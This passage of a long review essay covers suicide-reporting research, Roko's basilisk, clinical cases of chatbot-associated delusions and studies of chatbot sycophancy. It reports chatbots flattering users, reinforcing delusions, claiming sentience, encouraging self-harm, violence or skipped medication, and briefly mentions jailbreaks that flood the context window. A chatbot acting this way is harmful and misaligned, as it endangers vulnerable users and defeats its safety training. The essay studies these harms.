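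| The method the celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The increase in all suicides is the best measure of harm, because if publicity only changed how people died, deaths by the reported method would rise but the total would not. The larger increase for the reported method suggests that details of the method serve as instructions, in addition to any harm done by the celebrity's example.

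The estimate for general reporting is weak evidence that ordinary coverage is safe. It measures the effect of one more article, typically on the next day, while the celebrity estimate covers a wave of publicity over about four weeks. If every article multiplied the suicide rate by 1.002, about 60 more articles would produce the same 13% increase. The general studies also mixed potentially harmful articles with potentially protective ones.

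### How far to trust the 13%

The average may be too high because of publication bias. Studies that found little or no effect seemed to be missing from the literature, and a statistical test supported this. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of the three, the estimate fell to 10%.

*A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* raises the related objection that researchers usually choose which celebrity deaths to study, often without explaining how, and may pick those that seemed to have an effect. The pooled data fit this suspicion, since studies of one celebrity found an average rise of 17% and studies of several found 8%. But the studies of one celebrity also tended to be about entertainers, who may matter more to the public than the regional politicians in some of the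 others.

Confounding is harder to deal with. Something else may have changed at the same time as the news, and researchers can't tell from population totals whether the people who died had seen any reports. A much-loved actor's death may also distress people however carefully journalists cover it, so comparing the number of suicides before and after can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of how it was reported.

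After Williams's death, researchers found more suicides than expected in the United States, Canada and Australia. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* found no apparent increase in England and Wales, despite widespread reporting. People there may have felt less attached to him, or the coverage may have been more careful, but the death counts alone can't show whether either explanation is right.

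In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) tried to describe how suicide spreads instead of just counting extra deaths. Their model divides the US population into people who are thinking of suicide and people who are not, and includes the memory of those who have died. In the model, exposure to that memory can start suicidal thoughts or make someone who already has them more likely to die by suicide. The researchers fitted the model to data on suicide deaths and calls to the national crisis line, now the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which is available 24 hours a day.

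In the model, the contact rate that leads from suicidal thoughts to death tripled after Williams died and returned to normal within two weeks. The number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer. These figures assume that contagion normally causes 10% of suicides. The team also used helpline calls to measure suicidal thoughts, although calls can rise simply because the news publicises the helpline. The model is therefore better evidence about how contagion might unfold than about whether it occurred.

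The evidence supports a real increase in suicides after prominent celebrity suicides, probably somewhat below 13% on average. The timing and the matching by gender are hard to explain otherwise, and the estimate was still about 10% when the reviewers included weaker studies.

### The Papageno effect

Other stories about suicide seem to protect people. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories about people who came through a crisis. Researchers named it after Papageno in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who prepares to take his own life before others persuade him not to.

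The first study of the effect found fewer suicides after news reports of this kind, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*. *Is the narrative the message* found that suicides declined after protective stories, rose after potentially harmful ones, and changed little after reports that were neither. The paper also describes a song by the hip-hop artist Logic whose title was a crisis line's number. Calls to the line increased greatly, and there were fewer suicides when people discussed the song most on social media.

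These comparisons have the same confounding problem as the celebrity studies. Randomised trials avoid it by assigning stories to participants at random. The few trials so far suggest that stories of coping reduce suicidal thoughts, but they don't show that the stories prevent deaths.

The people most at risk from media content about suicide may also benefit most from some of it. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which people vulnerable to suicidal thoughts benefited especially from stories of recovery. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite studies of individuals in which other media content worsened mood and suicidal thoughts, particularly in people who had considered suicide before. Keeping the whole subject from susceptible readers could therefore deprive them of helpful recovery stories.

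### Reporting guidelines

In 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for journalists on reporting suicide. It later revised them with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, most recently in 2023. The current version advises journalists to say where readers can find help, to tell stories of coping, and to take particular care with celebrity deaths. It also advises them to leave out the method, the location and the contents of any note, to avoid sensational headlines, and not to blame the death on a single cause.

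The guidelines are usually voluntary, although some national press codes include them. They leave journalists free to report that someone has died by suicide.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines appeared, the share of articles that left out the suicide method rose by about a third, the share that gave accurate facts about suicide and its prevention rose by 56%, and the share that avoided a single-cause explanation rose by 16%. For most other recommendations, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether reporting had changed. The share of articles that said where to find help may have risen greatly, for example, but the confidence interval ran from a slight fall to a thirteenfold rise.

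All these studies compared reporting before and after the guidelines, so other changes in journalism could explain some of the improvement. One South Korean study compared online news from 2004 with articles from 2013.

Only three studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, examined deaths. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with a substantial fall or rise. The effect of even perfect guidelines would be hard to detect this way. If one celebrity death a year raised suicides by 13% for four weeks, preventing the entire increase would lower the annual total by only about 1%.

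The Austrian result is more encouraging, because the fall was clearest in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. But some of the reviewers wrote several of the studies they pooled, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

Guidelines on suicide reporting help only if journalists follow them, and *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* notes that awareness and compliance remain low in many countries. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* found only small improvements in print reporting on suicide in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu between 2016 and 2023, although India's press council had adopted the WHO guidelines in 2019.

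An automatic checker could give journalists feedback before publication, as a flash analyser does for broadcasters. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus both agreed well with two human reviewers when assessing 40 articles against the WHO guidelines. But this agreement doesn't show which articles would have harmed a reader.

Tests of chatbots in 2025 and 2026 looked for similar behaviour, such as withholding methods and directing people to help, with mixed results. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* reviews one test in which ChatGPT and Claude answered questions about methods directly, and another in which 48% of commercial apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services. In the simulated teenage conversations of *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a prompt telling chatbots to consider the user's age cut safety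 failures from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, counted an average of 15.1 warning signs per trial in companion apps and 5.0 in general chatbots. Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, warn that too much caution can also be harmful, because a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation may leave a user feeling abandoned. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of answers contained evidence-based prevention content. These tests assessed chatbots' responses and did not measure their effects on users.

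### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument relied on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

That work concerns puzzles such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the leading theory, recommends it. But a player facing an exact copy of themselves knows that both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperating here because it accounts for the connection between the two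 choices, even though neither causes the other.

Roko suggested that such a connection could also link a person today with an AI in the future, and that the AI could use it to make threats. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning, which comes down to four premises:

1. A future superintelligent AI will act on the values that humanity would hold after careful reflection, and will want to have been created as early as possible.
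2. If people expect that AI to punish them for giving too little towards a good outcome, they will give more.
3. The AI can commit itself to the punishment under a theory like Yudkowsky's, even though punishing people later cannot change what they did.
4. The threat can influence only people who can work out what the AI would do, and people who have thought about this argument are best able to.

According to Roko's argument, the AI may punish people who understood the danger and did not give everything they could. Just reading it would then put the reader at risk, which is why people called it a basilisk.

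In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger points out that Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build an AI of this kind. Popular accounts often reverse this and present it as an appeal for donations.

### Why the argument fails

Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and gains it nothing. This objection is decisive under causal decision theory, but Roko had chosen a different decision theory partly to avoid it.

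A stronger objection, which applies even if the AI uses timeless decision theory, is that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out. To rule out a bluff, a person would need to know in great detail how the AI makes decisions, as the player who faces an exact copy does. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried.

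People can also refuse to give in to blackmail. Threatening someone who never yields gains the blackmailer nothing, so a firm policy of refusal removes the reason for the threat. According to the Alignment Forum, however, nobody has yet worked out a full formal theory of which agents can be blackmailed.

Finally, an AI that acted on humanity's considered values would presumably reject torture, because most people do. This objection rules out the benevolent AI in the first premise, but not every malicious one. The need for detailed knowledge is a more general objection because it applies whatever the AI's values are.

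### The ban and the publicity

Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, partly in capitals, not to think in detail about such blackmailers. He said he was banning the post to prevent nightmares and to avoid giving a future AI a motive for blackmail. He then deleted the post and its comments and prohibited further discussion. The ban lasted several years.

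Many outsiders took this to mean he believed the argument. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had feared someone might find a version that worked, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify even a small risk. He also regretted shouting at Roko.

Even a tiny chance of harm is a reason not to spread an idea that has no benefits. But once people have heard a frightening idea, discussing it has a benefit, because they can learn why it is wrong. Other LessWrong users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and deleting the post also removed their objections.

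The evidence that Roko's basilisk caused distress is very thin. Roko reported second-hand that one unnamed person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had been severely worried and had terrible nightmares. Slate later made a stronger claim, quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, that the idea had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

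The idea could plausibly frighten someone prone to anxiety or obsessive thoughts. That distress would be a real harm caused by the idea's meaning, even though the threatened punishment is imaginary. But without knowing how many people read the argument and how many became ill, nobody can estimate the risk or say whether another frightening idea would have affected the same people.

The ban made the argument famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, and wrongly inferred that the forum's users accepted the argument. The users could not correct this on LessWrong because the subject was banned. *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) says that RationalWiki ranked highly in Google searches, so journalists writing about LessWrong found the story and repeated it. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned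 the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

This is a good example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. It doesn't prove that suppression usually fails, because, as a commenter on Bensinger's post observed, people don't hear about the cases where it works. Yudkowsky's public outburst may also have attracted more attention than the deletion did.

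### Guidance and prohibition

The suicide guidelines and the LessWrong ban both aimed to protect people from content that could harm them through its meaning, but the guidelines began with evidence of harm. Researchers had counted deaths and could identify details, such as the method, that journalists could leave out while still reporting the news. People could also continue to criticize the guidelines, and later versions gave more space to stories of recovery.

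Suicide reporting guidelines are easier to justify than the ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, even though nobody has shown that the guidelines reduce deaths. Readers lose little under the guidelines, because they still learn who died and can still debate the causes. The ban hid a whole argument, including the reasons for rejecting it, because of one reported case of distress and a fear of versions that nobody had devised.

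In Yudkowsky's defence, the idea was new, so he had no record of harm to consult, and he had to decide quickly. He could still have removed the post without a public rebuke, or left it up and calmly explained its flaws. The explanation might have reassured the person who had nightmares, although nobody has tested whether refuting the basilisk reduces the fear it causes.

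## Delusions in chatbot users: the clinical evidence

Psychiatrists have treated people whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. These cases are much better evidence than the second-hand report of nightmares about Roko's basilisk. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear contrary evidence. Delusions are AI-associated if they begin or grow while the person is using a chatbot, or if they centre on the chatbot the person is using. The press usually calls this "AI psychosis", although it isn't an official diagnosis and doctors disagree about how far the chatbot is to blame.

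### One patient, two episodes

In *You're Not Crazy*, psychiatrists describe their patient Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never had psychosis or mania, a state of extreme energy and elevated mood. She had worked with language models and understood the technology well.

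After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. She asked it mundane questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

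Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and jumping from one idea to the next. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had long conversations about their relationship. Three months later, after losing sleep because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she spent three days in hospital.

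In the chat logs from before the first episode, ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged the belief as it formed, which a television or radio could not have done. By the second episode she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her psychiatrists concluded that those delusions had arisen largely without its encouragement. She had lost sleep and was taking the stimulant before both episodes, and either can contribute to psychosis. She also described a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. The logs are good evidence that a chatbot helped her first delusion develop, but nobody can tell whether she would have stayed well without it.

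### Searching hospital records

Two research teams have looked for similar patients in hospital records. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published the larger study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The team searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept the patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes.

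This left 73 patients. The raters classed 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no chatbot use recorded in their notes.

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026 had AI psychosis, or 0.013%. That total includes people without psychosis, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

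For 17 of the 28 (61%), this was their first psychotic episode. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N+1, reports that the figure was 29% among patients with delusions about AI and 18% among the harmless users. Sheffield explains this by saying that early psychosis is confusing, and people who are "hungry for answers" turn to a chatbot to make sense of it.

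That is plausible, but the patients with AI psychosis were also younger, and younger people may use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. Another possible reason, mentioned by ScienceAlert, is that technological themes are particularly common in first-episode delusions. This doesn't easily explain why first episodes were twice as common in the AI psychosis group as among patients whose delusions were also about AI.

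The raters also judged the chatbot's role, using four categories that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

| Role | What the chatbot does | What would probably have happened without it | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | No psychosis, at least not then | 3 |
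| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | A milder illness | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user, who may act on it | A vaguer delusion, or one the person did not act on | 1 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | The same illness with another theme | 6 |

The raters classed the chatbot as a catalyst in only three cases, so it must have had some other role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. A first episode was therefore not necessarily one that a chatbot caused. These categories are uncertain because nobody has clinically validated the rating system, and because the raters had to work out the order of events from notes that doctors had written for other purposes.

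Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. The excess is consistent with a riskier model, but also with more people using chatbots and more doctors knowing to ask about them.

The Danish study covered the psychiatric services of a region with about 1.4 million residents. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, which they had asked ChatGPT to list. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements.

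Researchers identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. Delusions had worsened in 11. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used chatbots to fixate on calories. Others involved mania or compulsive use. The researchers also found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

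The 11 patients with worsened delusions were about 0.02% of the total, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both figures depend on what doctors happened to write down.

### Why the counts may be too low or too high

The Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers could find only the patients who mentioned them. ChatGPT was the only chatbot included by name in the search terms. Neither study could count people who never sought psychiatric care. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not reveal what they told it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*.

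Clinicians' impressions vary widely. Torous, who specialises in psychosis, expected an influx of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* reports that a psychiatrist named Taylor had not treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered, though he had begun asking his patients about their use. By contrast, Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a Vanderbilt psychologist saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, some of whom had no earlier mental illness. These seven may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study, so they are not necessarily further evidence.

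The counts could also be too high, because delusions have long incorporated new technology. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace this back more than a century. Many people with psychosis have believed that the radio or television was speaking to them, and Torous notes that no one would reasonably blame the device for their illness. At Vanderbilt, as many patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use as had AI psychosis. Some of the patients with AI psychosis might have had much the same illness without a chatbot, especially the six whose delusions were about the chatbot itself.

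*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his freelance work with AI. He also had a history of drug-induced psychosis, and tests pointed to recent use of cannabis and anabolic steroids. His doctors thought the drugs had contributed significantly. They considered AI a likely aggravating factor because he was working longer and longer hours with it and hardly sleeping. Someone who found his case through a keyword search could easily mistake it for a clear case of AI psychosis.

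Notes about harmful chatbot use became more frequent over time in the Danish records, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff knowing more about the technology. The two studies are good evidence that psychiatric services see such patients, but they don't establish how often chatbots harm people.

### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI can observe conversations that never reach a doctor. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues were still using the estimate in August 2026, in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). They calculate that it amounts to about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, and caution that nobody outside the company has validated OpenAI's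 estimate.

The 560,000 people showed only possible signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of these are false alarms, so the figure is not a count of people harmed.

More importantly, people who already have psychosis or mania use chatbots. Suppose that 0.35% of users had such an illness before they first used ChatGPT, and a fifth of them showed signs of it in any given week. OpenAI would then find signs in 0.07% of users even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse.

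Measuring the rate of harm would require counting cases of new or worsened illness over a period and comparing that rate with the rate in similar people who did not use the chatbot. OpenAI's estimate is a weekly snapshot, so the same person can be counted in many different weeks. It may also miss some people who are being harmed, such as a user whose delusion reads like an ordinary business plan.

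The 38 Danish patients are also 0.07% of the patients in that study, but this is a coincidence. The Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over nearly three years and includes eating disorders. OpenAI's estimate is more useful as a measure of how many people may be talking to a chatbot during a crisis. The quality of the chatbot's replies matters to these people whether or not it contributed to the crisis.

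### Did the chatbot cause the illness?

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish student in his twenties whose case is among the clearest in which a chatbot may have been a catalyst. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters.

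Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the US tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He recovered gradually after a hospital stay. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

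Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, with or without a chatbot, and the heavy use might have been an early sign of the episode. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. Nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says doctors don't know for sure.

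It is easier to show that a chatbot made an existing illness worse. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved very little. A support worker then learned that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. It had repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

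His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take his medicine. They also helped him cut down on the chatbot and join a support group. His delusions weakened over about three months. Because his doctors made these changes at once, it's unclear how much each one helped, though his improvement closely followed how regularly he had the injections. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot interfered with treatment than that its agreement strengthened his delusions.

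In other patients, the chatbot seems to have played a smaller part. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case in which doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

Dated chat logs, combined with the family's account, could help to separate these possibilities by showing whether the first strange beliefs came before the heavy use. If they did, the chatbot was not a catalyst, though it could still have been an amplifier. Sarma's group is now collecting patients' logs to compare with their medical histories.

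Doctors can also observe what happens when the person stops using the chatbot. Torous gives the example of someone who is developing schizophrenia and believes that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. If the chatbot was an amplifier, stopping should bring some relief. But patients in hospital usually start medication and get more sleep at the same time as they stop, as Ms. A did, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

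To rule out coincidence, researchers would need to record how a large group of people use chatbots before any of them become ill, then check whether heavy users develop psychosis more often than otherwise similar people. Even this comparison could mislead, because loneliness or insomnia might lead to both heavy use and psychosis. A trial that randomly offered some patients help with cutting down on chatbot use would avoid that problem and be far easier to justify than assigning people to a flattering chatbot.

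So far, there is reasonably good evidence that chatbots can amplify delusions, but only weak evidence that they can cause them in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Torous goes further and says that chatbots very rarely act as catalysts. He points out that patients are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. But people with delusions believe them, so few would blame a chatbot for causing them.

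### Delusions, psychosis and the case for a new diagnosis

Critics such as James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, object that most of these people have delusions but few have full psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the reported cases with the standard symptoms of psychosis, and their findings largely support him. Delusions were by far the most common feature, while hallucinations were rare and disordered speech was not prominent. Users often withdrew from other people but were intensely sociable with the chatbot. Some willingly let it make their decisions, whereas patients with classic psychosis may feel that an outside force is controlling them against their will.

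Tong and colleagues see more resemblance to schizophrenia. They emphasise how bizarre many of the delusions are and how badly they disrupt daily life, and they treat the social withdrawal as a possible symptom in its own right. Both papers rely heavily on press reports, which rarely include a full psychiatric examination, so neither can settle the question.

Some of the hospital cases don't fit MacCabe's description either. Ms. A was disorganised as well as deluded, and the Danish student had severe mania. But people usually reach a psychiatric ward only when they are very ill, so such cases are probably not typical. "AI-associated delusions" is the safer general name, and doctors can still diagnose psychosis or mania in patients who have either.

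Au Yeung and colleagues also set out the arguments for and against recognising a separate condition. Recognition might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, and agreed criteria would let researchers in different places count cases by the same standard. It could also put pressure on developers to make their products safer. They cite gaming disorder, which drew attention to problem gaming after it entered the diagnostic manuals. They add that these cases do seem partly new, because the chatbot actively helps to elaborate the delusion. The nearest established idea is *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion.

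Existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, however, may already cover many of the patients, and doctors routinely record stresses that contributed to an episode. The name "AI psychosis" also implies a cause that nobody has established. It may add to stigma and could draw attention away from other harms, such as worsened eating disorders. People might also learn the label online or from a chatbot and start to interpret their own experiences through it.

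Most of the benefits don't require a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that doctors take a "technological history" by asking which chatbots a patient uses, for how long, whether at night, and what happens when the patient stops. Health services could also collect reports of suspected harm, as they do for drug side effects.

A separate diagnosis would be easier to defend if these patients recovered differently from other people with delusions, or needed different treatment, but there are too few detailed cases to tell. The Danish student was still well seven months after he left hospital, while Ms. A relapsed within three months.

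## How chatbots reinforce delusions, and how this is tested

Doctors can rarely tell how much a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. Researchers can more easily study what chatbots write to people with delusional beliefs, and have done so using real chat logs and staged conversations. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user rather than give accurate answers.

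### From approval to a shared delusion

Sycophancy begins in training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they score its sample replies and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists criteria the company uses for scoring, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. People often like replies that agree with them, so rewarding replies that users like partly rewards agreement.

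This doesn't explain how a delusion can grow over weeks. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points to the context window, the text a model can draw on when it writes a reply. The original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, while some recent models can use hundreds of times as much. In a long conversation, the window fills with the user's claims and the chatbot's earlier answers. The model tends to continue the patterns in this text, so it increasingly writes in the user's terms. Attackers exploit the same tendency by filling the window with examples of forbidden behaviour to make a model's safety training less effective.

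Some chatbots also store details between conversations, so a new session can start from the same assumptions. Users can also carry context over by hand. In one log, a chatbot wrote a ritual message meant to preserve its personality, and the user pasted it into many later conversations.

A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without praising the user. If a man believes he lives in a computer simulation and the chatbot calmly advises him on how to stay safe inside it, the advice presupposes that the simulation is real. Nicholls and colleagues call this mirroring of a user's worldview "perspective sycophancy", as distinct from open praise.

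### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

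OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and the model had learned to please them.

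Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The faulty update was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the reported cases of AI-associated delusions. GPT-4o itself remained in use, and even its original May 2024 release did badly when Nicholls and colleagues tested it.

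OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if its metrics were good. In August 2025 it described further changes, including directing users to crisis lines and sending human reviewers conversations that suggested a risk of physical harm. GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o as the default model.

### What the chat logs contain

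Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a language model to label them in every message. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

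The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. They often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and claimed that it had enormous implications. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

Romance and claims of sentience often appeared together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation might become romantic.

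Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33.3% elsewhere.

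These logs show how chatbots behaved in conversations that went badly. The researchers had no logs from unaffected users, so they can't say whether the same behaviours are rarer in ordinary conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 users in the same research project to ask who was influencing whom. For each user message, their model estimates the odds that it endorses a delusion:

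log-odds = α + β₁ · (influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages) + β₂ · (influence of the user's own)

Each influence rises sharply after a delusional message and then fades. A corresponding equation describes the chatbot's messages. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs much worse.

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker effect on users that faded more slowly. On average, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest effect on its later ones, raising the log-odds of another by 1.09, which roughly triples the odds. This would be expected if the model continues patterns in its context window, which includes its own replies.

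The analysis shows that the chatbot's messages helped predict the user's, but not that they caused them. For example, a developing manic episode could make a user's messages steadily more delusional while the chatbot's replies only echoed them. The analysis also doesn't independently confirm the first study, because the logs came from the same project.

### Testing single messages

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one message and grade the reply. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages reflecting symptoms of psychosis, such as paranoia and grandiosity, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who didn't know which version had produced each reply rated it as completely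 appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

In the main analysis, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones with the free version, and about 9 times as high with the paid GPT-5. Analyzing each version separately gave odds ratios of 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5.

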